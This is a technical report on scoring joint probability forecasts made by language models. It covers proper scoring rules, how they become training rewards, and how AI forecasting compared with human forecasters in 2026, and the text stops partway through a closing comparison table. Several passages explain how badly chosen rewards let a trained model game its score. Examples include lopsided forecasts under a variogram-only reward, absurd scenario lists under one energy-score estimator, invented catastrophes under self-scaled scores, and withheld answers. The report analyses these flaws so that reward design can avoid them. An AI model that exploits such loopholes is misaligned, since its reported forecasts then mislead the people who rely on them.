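# Scoring Joint Forecasts by Language Models in Training and Evaluation

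## What a joint forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A joint forecast is a probability distribution over several uncertain outcomes taken together. A weather service that publishes one probability for heavy rain tomorrow and another for strong wind has made two separate forecasts. If it also publishes the probability that both will happen, it has made a joint forecast. Meteorologists began working out how to score probability forecasts in the mid-twentieth century, but most of the methods they and later statisticians developed score one outcome at a time. Joint forecasts have become more important with language models, because anyone can ask a model linked questions about the future, and its developers can train it on the scores of its answers.

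The running example is a possible strike by dockworkers. On May 1, someone asks a language model whether the strike will begin within 90 days, on what day it will begin, how much trade it will cost in dollars, and how these answers change if the government intervenes, say by ordering the two sides into arbitration. The forecast for any one of these outcomes alone is a marginal. A list of marginals leaves out the dependence between the outcomes, which is how they move together. For example, an early strike may cost more because it catches importers with low stocks.

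The fourth question has two readings, which Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a benchmark that asks models to forecast simulated worlds. A "natural conditional" reveals a fact about the future and asks for the forecast again, while an "interventional" one changes the world and asks what follows. In the strike example, the two can change the forecast in opposite directions. Governments tend to step in when a strike does damage, so news that the government has intervened may raise the expected loss even if intervention shortens strikes. The first reading can be answered from a joint forecast that includes intervention among its outcomes, by dividing the probability of "intervention and high loss" by the probability of intervention. Such a forecast is not enough by itself to answer the second. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports a suggestion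 from researchers in the field to add the common causes of intervention and loss as further variables and compare cases that differ only in the intervention. Alexander knows of no studies of how well that works.

### Four forms of answer

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists single values, distributions, categories and event probabilities among the forecasts that language models produce. A model can combine these in at least four ways to forecast several outcomes at once.

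A model can give a joint forecast by filling in a grid. If a strike can start in May, June, July or never, the loss falls into one of four bands, and intervention is yes or no, the grid has 32 cells, and the model gives each a probability so that they sum to one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) used a small version, asking models how likely one financial asset was to land in a given band on the next trading day, and then how likely two assets were to land in given bands together. A grid captures all the dependence between the variables, but only as finely as its bands. With monthly bands, a strike that starts on June 1 is treated the same as one that starts on June 30. Finer bands fix this but add cells, and 90 possible start days plus "never" already make 728. As Alexander points out, ten yes-or-no variables have 2<sup>10</sup> branches, which is too many to ask a person to fill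 in, but a model can do it with somewhat more computation.

The model can also write out perhaps a hundred scenarios, such as "the strike begins June 12, trade worth 1.4 billion dollars is lost, the government stays out" or "no strike". Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble. A reader can estimate the probability of any outcome by counting the scenarios in which it happens, and this includes combinations nobody thought to ask about in advance. Counting works poorly for rare outcomes. An outcome with a true probability of 1 in 500 will be missing from about four in five sets of a hundred independent scenarios, and a reader who counts zero cannot tell whether the outcome is unlikely or impossible.

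A chain of conditional answers starts with the probability of a strike, then gives the distribution of start days if there is one, the distribution of losses for each start day, and the chance of intervention given all of these. Multiplying along the chain gives the joint forecast, so in principle this form loses no information. But it requires a separate loss forecast for every possible start day, and a model that supplies only a few leaves the rest of the joint forecast unspecified. Questions that reverse the order of the chain ("if the loss is large, how likely is it that the strike began in June?") require a calculation, and the model's direct answer may disagree with the result. Only one branch actually happens, so most of the conditional answers can't be checked against an outcome.

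The last form is a set of quantiles for each quantity. For the loss, these might be a 10th percentile of zero, a median of 1 billion dollars and a 90th percentile of 4 billion. Lee and colleagues collect numerical forecasts this way, with five percentiles per quantity. Quantiles are compact and easy to check, but they leave the far tails unspecified and omit the dependence between quantities. Percentiles for the day and the loss, for example, don't show whether early or late strikes cause larger losses.

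### Scoring one outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast, given the actual outcome. In this report, the number is a penalty, so lower is better. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) wrote their scores as rewards, and readers of the older literature have to flip the signs. In their review of the theory, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) find that most recent work uses penalties.

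Write $S(P, y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is $P$ and the outcome is $y$, and $S(P, Q)$ for the average penalty that a forecaster expects who believes $Q$ and reports $P$. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a proper rule no report has a better expected score than the honest one. Under a strictly proper rule every other report has a worse one.

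Some plausible-looking formulas fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a forecasting website, considers a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. The equivalent penalty is one minus that probability. This rule rewards exaggerated forecasts. Someone who knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six expects a penalty of 0.28 for saying 17%, 0.20 for saying 5%, and 0.17 for saying 0%.

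The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, repairs this by squaring:

$$\text{Brier}(p, y) = (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model gives the strike a probability of 0.7. The penalty is 0.09 if the strike begins in time and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from saying so, and 0.25 from saying 0.9. In general someone who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects a penalty of $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no report can change, and the second is the cost of misreporting. (Some authors sum the Brier score over both "yes" and "no", which doubles every number.)

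The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Log}(p, y) = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } y = 1 \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } y = 0. \end{cases}$$

The log score gives the same forecast of 0.7 a penalty of 0.36 if the strike begins and 1.20 if it does not. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme errors far more than the Brier score does. Metaculus compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The penalty for the 99.9% forecast is about 0.009 lower if the event happens and 2.3 higher if it does not. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong has an infinite penalty, while the Brier score is at most 1. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the probability density at the observed value replaces $p$. A list of scenarios has no density, so anyone who wants to apply the log score to an ensemble must first smooth it into a curve.

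Neither score, in these forms, takes account of near misses. If the strike begins in July, a forecast that put everything on June does no better than one that put everything on May. A guide from a software library, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, describes the usual remedy for ordered categories, which is to score cumulative probabilities ("by the end of May", "by the end of June") and add up the results. The all-on-June forecast then has a penalty of 1 and the all-on-May forecast a penalty of 2. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, carries this over to a quantity with no categories at all. It takes the Brier score of the forecast "the value will be at most $x$" and adds it up over every threshold $x$:

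$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no greater than $x$, $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 when the outcome $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The right-hand version is the practical one for ensembles. It is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, minus half the average distance between scenarios.

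Suppose a model gives equal chances to a loss of 1 billion dollars and a loss of 3 billion, and the loss comes to 3 billion. The average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is 1. Two independent draws differ by 2 half of the time and by 0 otherwise, so their average difference is 1. The CRPS subtracts half of that difference from the average distance to the outcome, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, in billions of dollars. It would also be 0.5 if the loss came to 1 billion. A forecaster who held the same belief but reported only 2 billion would get a worse score of 1 in either case, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel state that the CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean and that it is the most popular score for numerical quantities in meteorology.

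Under a proper score, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief. If the score is strictly proper, a forecaster who makes the best use of extra information also has a better expected score than one who makes the best use of less, according to *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026). Neither property determines how two wrong forecasts rank. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a score means choosing which errors matter. This choice matters for language models because they are imperfect forecasters.

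### Why separate scores are not enough

An obvious way to score a joint forecast, scoring each part and adding up the results, has a problem that appears even with only two events. Suppose the true probabilities for two events from the example, "the strike starts in June" and "the loss exceeds 1 billion dollars", are as follows.

| | Loss above 1 billion dollars | Loss of 1 billion dollars or less |
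|---|---|---|
| **Starts in June** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Does not start in June** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each event has a probability of 0.5, and usually either both happen or neither does. One forecaster reports this table, and another treats the events as independent and puts 0.25 in every cell. Both give 0.5 for June and 0.5 for the large loss. A report of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so both forecasters total 0.50 on every occasion, and more data will never separate them. The log score would not separate them either, because any score computed only from the marginals is the same for both. A third forecaster who had the dependence backwards, with 0.1 where the truth is 0.4 and 0.4 where it is 0.1, would also total 0.50.

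If the strike begins in June, the chance of a large loss is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 under the true table, 0.5 under the independent one, and 0.2 under the backwards one. An insurer that covers only a June start combined with a large loss would pay out with probability 0.4, but if it relied on the independent forecast, it would base its premium on a probability of 0.25. A proper score applied to all four cells at once does distinguish the tables, and the theory of joint scores gives the exact margins.

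### From score to reward

Developers turn a scoring rule into a training signal by changing its sign. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. Developers take a question whose answer is already known, show the model only the information available before a cutoff date, and sample eight rollouts, each a separate line of reasoning that ends in a probability. They score each probability against the outcome, subtract the group's average reward, and adjust the model to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The method belongs to the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) family, which is based on comparing several rollouts on one question. Suppose four rollouts on the strike give forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The 0.8 rollout gets the highest Brier reward if the strike happened,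 and the 0.5 rollout gets the highest if it did not, so a single question always pushes the model toward one extreme. But over many similar questions of which 70% end in "yes", the 0.7 forecast has the highest average reward, 0.015 above the group average, compared with 0.005 above it for 0.6 and 0.8.

Because the reward has the same properties as the score, the honest forecast is still the best one for a model to learn. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves this for agents that forecast the same question on several dates, provided that the score is strictly proper and that any extra penalty for badly formatted answers vanishes when the format is right. It also warns that the log score is no longer exactly proper once programmers put a floor under the probabilities to avoid infinite penalties. Unreadable answers need a penalty too, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025)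 sets out two options, a Brier penalty of 1 and a milder one of 0.25, which equals the penalty for forecasting 50%. An honest and well-informed forecast never has a higher expected penalty than 0.25, but an overconfident model could do better by giving no answer. If the reward adds up separate scores for the marginals, it can't distinguish between joint forecasts with the same marginals. All three tables in the two-by-two example earn the same reward, so training does not favor one over another.

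### How well language models forecast in late 2026

On ordinary questions about single events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the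 institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that it expects to become less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair for questions that have a public market price.

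Much less is known about conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still placed AI below top superforecasters. Conditional questions are difficult partly because forecasts on them are hard to test. Lee and colleagues point out that we observe only one timeline, so we can never see both what an intervention did and what would have happened without it. Simulated worlds can show both, and in them the models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute already asks leading models how the risk of catastrophe would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, as part of its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard updated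 weekly.

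## Theory of scores for several outcomes at once

Adding separate scores for a strike's date and its cost cannot distinguish two forecasters who agree about each quantity but disagree about how the two are related. Statisticians have proposed several scores for joint forecasts that can distinguish them. These scores differ in what the forecaster must supply, how heavily they penalize errors in the dependence between the quantities, and which errors they miss.

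This example again uses the true table for the events "the strike starts in June" and "the loss exceeds 1 billion dollars", which gives probability 0.4 to both events, 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each event without the other. The independent forecast gives 0.25 to every cell. The expected penalties below are long-run averages when outcomes follow the true table.

### The log score and the Brier score on a grid

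The log score carries over unchanged:

$$\text{Log}(P, y) = -\ln p(y),$$

where $y$ now stands for the whole list of outcomes and $p(y)$ for the probability of that cell, or for the joint density if the quantities are continuous. The true forecast has a penalty of 0.92 when one of the 0.4 cells happens and 2.30 otherwise, which averages 1.194. The independent forecast always has a penalty of 1.386. Information theorists call the gap between them the mutual information of the two events, meaning how much news of one reduces uncertainty about the other.

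Logarithms turn products into sums, so a developer can also score each answer in a chain of conditional answers separately and add the penalties. If both events happen, the penalty is −ln 0.5 for June plus −ln 0.8 for a large loss given June, which again totals −ln 0.4.

The log score is strictly proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that it is the only differentiable proper score that depends solely on the density at the observed outcome. This makes it simple, but the joint version still gives an infinite penalty when an outcome with a stated probability of zero occurs, and it still requires smoothing scenarios into a density. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that when the outcome falls in the tails of the scenarios, the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing, and that this problem is worse in several dimensions.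 Densities also have no upper limit. If officials publish losses rounded to the nearest 100 million dollars, a forecast made of very narrow spikes at the round numbers gets an arbitrarily low penalty without any insight into strikes. Scoring the probability of the whole rounding interval prevents this.

The joint Brier score adds up squared errors over all cells of a grid:

$$\text{Brier}(P, y) = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbf{1}\{c = y\}\big)^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_c p_c^2.$$

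The true forecast averages 0.66 and the independent one 0.75. The gap of 0.09 is the sum of the squared errors in the four cells, 4 × 0.15². This score is also strictly proper, and it never exceeds 2, but it barely rewards precision on fine grids. On a grid of 5,000 cells, a forecast spread evenly over all of them has a penalty of 0.9998, and one spread evenly over 500 cells that include the outcome has a penalty of 0.998. The tenfold gain in precision lowers the penalty by less than 0.002, whereas the log score would fall from 8.5 to 6.2. As with a single quantity, neither score rewards near misses.

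### The energy score

The energy score does reward near misses. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between points:

$$\text{ES}(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\|X - y\|^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 2.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast, $\|\cdot\|$ is straight-line distance, and $\beta$ is usually 1. For a single quantity with $\beta = 1$, the formula is the CRPS. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains the two terms intuitively: the first alone would favor a single best guess, and the second rewards forecasts that express uncertainty. The score is strictly proper for every distribution in which the average of $\|X\|^{\beta}$ is finite, so a smaller $\beta$ allows forecasts with very heavy tails. At $\beta = 2$ the score is no longer strictly proper, because it reduces to the squared error of the forecast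 mean.

The four outcomes in the table can be treated as the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Two independent draws from the true table are 0.801 apart on average, and the expected penalty of an honest forecast is half of that, 0.400. The forecast that assumes independence has an expected penalty of 0.427.

The energy score needs only scenarios, and from $m$ of them one computes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \|X_i - y\| \;-\; \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \|X_i - X_j\|.$$

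Jordan and colleagues set $K = m^2$, which scores the list of scenarios as it stands. Waghmare and Ziegel set $K = m(m-1)$, which estimates the score of the distribution that the scenarios came from. The right choice for a language model depends on how it produced the scenarios. If it draws ten scenarios independently from the true table, its penalty with $K = m^2$ averages 0.440, which is worse than the 0.427 for an independent forecast stated as exact probabilities. But if the model writes all its scenarios as one list, it can exploit $K = m(m-1)$. For example, if losses of 1 billion and 3 billion dollars are equally likely, the list "1 billion, 3 billion" has a penalty of zero whichever loss occurs, and so does the absurd list "0, 1,000 billion". Two independent draws from the true distribution have an expected penalty of 0.5.

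### The wider family of kernel scores

Distance is only one way to measure how different two outcomes are. Any function $h(x, x')$ that satisfies one condition gives a proper score of the same shape, called a kernel score:

$$S_h(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\,h(X, y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,h(X, X').$$

The condition is that $h$ be symmetric and that $\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j h(x_i, x_j) \le 0$ for any outcomes $x_i$ and any weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to zero. Mathematicians call such a function conditionally negative definite. To see why it matters, write down what a forecaster loses by reporting $P$ while believing $Q$:

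$$\mathbb{E}\,h(X, Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,h(X, X') - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,h(Y, Y'),$$

with $X, X'$ drawn from $P$ and $Y, Y'$ from $Q$. The condition guarantees that this is never negative. In words, take the average distance between two draws from $P$ and the average distance between two draws from $Q$. The average distance between a draw from $P$ and a draw from $Q$ is never less than the midpoint of those two numbers. The score is strictly proper if the loss is zero only when $P = Q$.

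Geometrically, one can place every outcome at a point in an abstract space so that $h$ is the squared distance between points. The expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting $Q$ instead of the true distribution $P$ is then the squared distance between the average positions under $P$ and $Q$. The score is strictly proper only if different distributions always have different average positions.

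In *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) show that this family includes the Brier score, the CRPS, the energy score and the variogram score. The joint Brier score sets $h$ to 2 for any two different cells, so a near miss gets no credit. Another choice is $h = 1 - e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\lambda}$, which levels off at 1 and so limits how much one wildly wrong scenario can worsen the score. Using it requires choosing $\lambda$, which sets how close a scenario must be to the outcome to count as a near miss.

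Kernel scores penalize opposite mistakes equally. In joint Brier score, the penalty is 0.09 both for forecasting independence when the true table holds and for forecasting the true table's dependence when the events are independent. With the log score, the penalty is 0.193 for missing the dependence and 0.223 for forecasting it when it is absent. The lecture slides *Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025) list equal penalties for opposite mistakes as the defining property of kernel scores among proper scores that allow single-point forecasts.

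### Scores for means, differences and ranks

The remaining scores use only some features of the joint forecast. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses the forecast's means $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair:

$$\text{DS}(P, y) = \ln\det\Sigma + (y - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y - \mu).$$

The first term grows with the forecaster's stated uncertainty, and the second grows with the outcome's distance from the means, measured relative to that uncertainty. Apart from constants, the score is the log score of a normal distribution with the same means and covariances. It is proper for any forecast with finite variances and an invertible $\Sigma$. An ensemble needs more scenarios than quantities for its $\Sigma$ to be invertible.

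For two yes-or-no events, the means and the covariance determine all four cells, so a score based on them loses no information. The true table's average score is −1.219, and the independent table's is −0.773. For a date and a dollar amount, such a score can miss a good deal of the dependence. If very early and very late strikes are the expensive ones, the covariance may be zero, and a forecast with that pattern then gets the same score as one with no dependence. The formula also has to include the means, because no proper score can target the variance alone, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues note in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (2025). A score can, however, target the mean and the variance together.

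The variogram score, which the meteorologists Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed in 2015, compares differences between pairs of quantities:

$$\text{VS}(P, y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(\mathbb{E}|X_i - X_j|^p - |y_i - y_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are fixed and nonnegative, and $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1. The formula suits quantities of the same kind, such as the losses at several ports. If a forecaster expects losses at Los Angeles and Long Beach to differ by 200 million dollars and they differ by 900 million, the score penalizes the mismatch even if the forecast for each port was reasonable. The score is proper because each term is the squared error of a stated average, and the honest average minimizes expected squared error. With $p = 1$ and the single pair counted once, $|y_1 - y_2|$ in the two-by-two table is 1 when exactly one of the events happens. The true forecast gives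 that a probability of 0.2 and has an average score of 0.16, while the independent forecast gives it 0.5 and averages 0.25.

But the score is not strictly proper, because in this example it depends only on the probability of "exactly one". A forecast of 0.8 for both events, 0.1 for each event alone and 0 for neither also gives "exactly one" a probability of 0.2, so it also averages 0.16. Yet it puts June at 90% instead of 50% and rules out "neither", which happens 40% of the time. A model trained on the variogram score alone could settle on this forecast and lose no reward. GRPO would not correct it, because rollouts that give "exactly one" the same probability earn the same reward, however much they differ otherwise. With several ports, a model could likewise add a billion dollars to every port's predicted loss without changing its score. So the variogram score belongs in a reward only alongside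 a score that covers the marginals. *MUNDO* (2026), a generative model that fills in finer time steps, combines the variogram score with the energy score in training.

Copula-based scores try to isolate the dependence. A copula is what remains of a joint distribution after one replaces each quantity by its percentile rank in its own marginal. Every joint density is the product of the marginal densities and a copula density $c$, so the joint log score splits into two parts:

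$$-\ln p(y) = -\sum_i \ln p_i(y_i) \; - \; \ln c\big(F_1(y_1), \dots, F_d(y_d)\big).$$

The split is useful for diagnosis. In the table, where the counterpart of $c$ is the joint probability divided by the product of the marginal ones, the true forecast's 1.194 consists of 1.386 for the marginals and −0.193 for the dependence. The second part alone is a bad reward for getting the dependence right, because it also depends on the forecaster's own marginals. Someone who reports 0.08 for both events, 0.02 for each alone and 0.88 for neither expects −0.564, much better than the −0.193 for the true forecast. The false marginals of 10% inflate the credit for both events occurring together. In the full log score, the penalty for those marginals more than cancels the gain. If the evaluator computes the ranks from fixed marginals, such as historical ones, a proper score of the ranks is safe because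 the forecaster cannot shift the marginals.

### Why the gaps differ

| Forecast | Sum of two marginal Brier scores | Log | Joint Brier | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 1.194 | 0.66 | 0.400 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 0.427 | 0.25 |
| Backwards dependence | 0.50 | 2.025 | 1.02 | 0.506 | 0.52 |
| Lopsided | 0.82 | infinite | 0.98 | 0.627 | 0.16 |

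The gap between the true and the independent forecast is 0.19 for the log score and 0.03 for the energy score, but the raw numbers say little, since multiplying a score by ten would multiply the gap by ten and leave every incentive the same. What matters is how heavily a score weighs errors in the dependence compared with errors in the marginals. For a two-by-two table the weights can be worked out exactly. Take three yes-or-no questions: does the strike start in June, is the loss large, and does exactly one of these happen? Write $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ for the Brier scores of the forecast's answers. Then for every forecast and every outcome,

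$$\text{joint Brier} = B_1 + B_2 + B_3,$$
$$\text{energy} = 0.707\,B_1 + 0.707\,B_2 + 0.293\,B_3,$$
$$\text{variogram} = B_3.$$

The joint Brier score weighs the question about dependence as heavily as the other two, the energy score weighs it about 41% as heavily, and the variogram score counts only that question. The low weight in the energy score doesn't matter when two forecasts have identical marginals, because only $B_3$ then differs between them, and a constant multiplier does not affect how many questions it takes to tell them apart. It matters when the marginals are also wrong, as they usually are, because a model can then gain more from a small improvement in its dates than from a similar improvement in the dependence. The balance changes again with more quantities, and simulation studies have measured by how much.

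### Building a score from chosen features

The identity for the joint Brier score is a small example of a general method. Pic and colleagues build joint scores in two steps, which they call transformation and aggregation. Transformation means computing some feature $T$ of the outcome, computing the same feature for every scenario, and scoring the resulting forecast with a proper score $S$:

$$S_T(P, y) = S\big(T(P), T(y)\big).$$

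This is always proper, because a forecaster who is honest about the outcomes is automatically honest about anything calculated from them. Aggregation means adding up several such scores with fixed weights:

$$\text{Total}(P, y) = \sum_k w_k\, S_k\big(T_k(P), T_k(y)\big), \qquad w_k \ge 0.$$

For the strike, a developer might use the CRPS to score the start date, the total loss, and the loss per day of the strike, and the Brier score for the event "starts in June and costs more than 1 billion dollars". A hundred scenarios are enough to compute all four scores.

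Each part is easier to interpret than a single energy score. If a new version of the model scores better on date and total loss but worse on loss per day, it has probably misjudged how cost depends on duration, so the developer knows what to investigate. A worse energy score would show only that something in the forecast had deteriorated. Pic and colleagues argue that strictly proper scores tend to be harder to interpret because they have to compare whole distributions, and they recommend using both strictly proper and easily interpreted scores. They also point out that strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. It doesn't guarantee how forecasts close to the true distribution will rank, and in practice nobody has the true distribution.

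The sum is strictly proper if at least one part with a positive weight is. A transformed part is strictly proper if its score is strictly proper and its feature is reversible, meaning that the full outcome can be recovered from it. Converting dollars to euros is reversible, but adding up the losses of several ports is not. Adding the energy score to scores of simple features therefore makes the sum strictly proper in theory, though with a weight of 0.001 the energy score would hardly affect training.

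This condition is sufficient but not necessary. None of the three yes-or-no questions above determines the table alone, but together they do, and the sum of their Brier scores is strictly proper. On larger grids too, if only one joint forecast fits the honest answers to all the chosen questions, the sum of strictly proper scores for those answers is strictly proper. A developer can therefore test a proposed reward before training by looking for a wrong forecast that agrees with the truth on every question. If one exists, the model may learn to give that forecast.

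### Which combinations keep honesty optimal

A sum of proper scores with fixed positive weights is also proper, because an honest report minimizes the expected value of each score and therefore of the total. The scores can be of different types and in different units. Most other combinations are not proper, including some that look sensible.

A developer who wants a model to be right about both June and the loss might multiply the two Brier scores. On the true table, the honest answers of 50% and 50% give an average product of 0.0625. Answers of 70% and 30% give a lower, and therefore better, average of 0.0601. The events usually happen together or not at all, so opposite answers make it likely that at least one factor is small. Pic and colleagues, citing work by Florian Ziel and Kevin Berk, mention that multiplying positive scores can preserve propriety. This is true when developers multiply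 long-run averages, since honesty minimizes each average, but not when they multiply the scores of each forecast separately, as they would in a training reward.

Taking the smaller of the two penalties is worse. Honest answers then have a penalty of 0.25, while saying that a June start is certain and a large loss is impossible has an expected penalty of 0.1, because both answers are wrong only when there is a large loss without a June start.

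Weights that the forecaster can influence also break propriety. If a model can choose which of its answers count, or if its stated confidence sets the weight, it can shift weight away from questions it expects to do badly on. Weights that depend on the outcome cause a related problem, which weather services encountered when they tried to judge forecasts only on extreme events.

### Days against dollars

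The energy score measures distance, so when a forecast combines a date with a sum of money, the score depends on the units. Suppose one forecaster names the right day but misses the loss by 1 billion dollars, and another names the right loss but misses the day by ten. Their penalties are 1 and 10 with losses in billions, but 1,000 and 10 with losses in millions, which reverses their ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that multiplying every component by the same factor, as in a switch from kilometers per hour to knots, leaves energy-score comparisons unchanged. Their result does not cover changing the units of the loss alone. They also prove that energy scores are the only kernel scores that have this property and are also unaffected by shifting or rotating the axes. Rotation makes sense for the eastward and northward parts of a wind but not for days and dollars, so this theorem is no reason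 to prefer the energy score for a strike forecast in days and dollars.

The remedy is to divide each quantity by a fixed scale before measuring distances. An evaluator could use the typical spread in past strikes, say 20 days and 1.5 billion dollars, or ask users how many dollars of error they consider as bad as one day of error. If a few huge strikes would otherwise dominate the score, another option is to take the logarithm of one plus the loss, measured in a fixed unit. These transformations are all reversible, so the score stays strictly proper. But the scales determine whether training improves the model's forecasts of dates or of dollar losses, and there is no theorem for choosing the right ones.

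The evaluator has to fix the scales before seeing any forecasts and use the same ones for every forecaster. If scores were divided by the spread of the forecaster's own scenarios, much as statisticians often standardize data, a model trained on them would learn to add imaginary catastrophes. In the earlier example of equal chances of a loss of 1 billion or 3 billion dollars, the CRPS is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the honest penalty is 0.5 after division. If the model moves one percentage point of probability to a loss of 100 billion, the average CRPS barely rises, to 0.51, but the standard deviation jumps to 9.8, and the ratio falls to 0.05.

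The log and Dawid–Sebastiani scores avoid the problem, since a change of units adds the same constant to every forecaster's score. The problem is worse for the variogram score, which subtracts one quantity from another, because "days minus dollars" means nothing until both have a common scale. The multivariate CRPS, which *Scores for Multivariate Distributions and Level Sets* treats in one framework with the quadratic score, adds up the Brier scores of statements such as "the strike starts by day $s$ and costs at most $t$" over all $s$ and $t$. Switching from billions to millions multiplies every forecaster's total by the same factor. But the sum is infinite unless someone limits the ranges of $s$ and $t$, and a higher limit on dollars gives more weight to the date, so whoever sets the limits still has to choose how much each quantity counts.

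Fixed scales also leave questions unequally weighted. Pic and colleagues report David Bolin and Jonas Wallin's finding that sums of common scores put more emphasis on cases with larger uncertainty. When scores are averaged over many strikes, one strike at a giant port can outweigh dozens at small ports.

### Markets that price a joint grid

Roulston and Kaivanto (2024), in *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks*, describe a 2018 test of joint scoring with human forecasters in Britain. The test used six markets, one for each month from April to September, on the United Kingdom's average daily high temperature and total rainfall. The markets divided temperature into 127 bands and rainfall into 41, which made 5,207 combinations. Twenty-eight teams from British universities traded contracts that paid 1 credit if a given combination occurred, and the price of each contract served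 as the probability of that combination.

With so many cells, two traders would rarely want opposite sides of the same contract. An automated market maker solved this by always quoting a price. If $q_i$ is the number of contracts outstanding on cell $i$, the price is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}},$$

where $b$ controls how far a purchase moves prices. A trader who moves the prices from $p$ to $f$ and holds the contracts gains $b \ln(f_k / p_k)$ if cell $k$ occurs. This is the improvement in the joint log score, multiplied by $b$. The markets used $b = 500$, so doubling the probability of the cell that happened earned about 347 credits. Traders could also bet on temperature alone by buying all the rainfall cells in a temperature band. The formula then raises those cells in proportion and leaves the implied chances of rain within the band unchanged.

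Teams filled 23,284 orders after trading opened, many of them through their own programs. In mid-May the July market showed a negative relation between temperature and rainfall, consistent with past Julys, and all the markets moved toward the actual values as each month ended. This shows that people can trade on a large joint grid and produce sensible dependence between outcomes. The organizers acknowledge that six outcomes are too few to judge the forecasts' accuracy. They also concede that their prizes weakened the incentive for honesty. Credits tracked the log score, but only the ten highest-ranked teams won money, from 10,000 pounds down to 1,000, and a team that cares about its rank does not simply maximize its expected credits.

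Roulston and Kaivanto's larger purpose was to price greenhouse gas concentrations and global temperature together. A forecast of mild warming alone is ambiguous, because it may reflect a belief that the climate is insensitive or that governments will cut emissions. A joint grid separates the two beliefs. The strike question has a similar ambiguity, since a low expected loss could mean either that strikes cost little or that the government is likely to step in.

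### The scores compared

| Score | Proper | Strictly proper | Forecast must supply | Units | Blind spots and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of marginal scores | Yes | No | Marginals | Fixed weights needed to add days and dollars | All dependence |
| Joint log | Yes | Yes | Cell probabilities or a joint density | Do not affect comparisons | Near misses; infinite penalty at zero probability |
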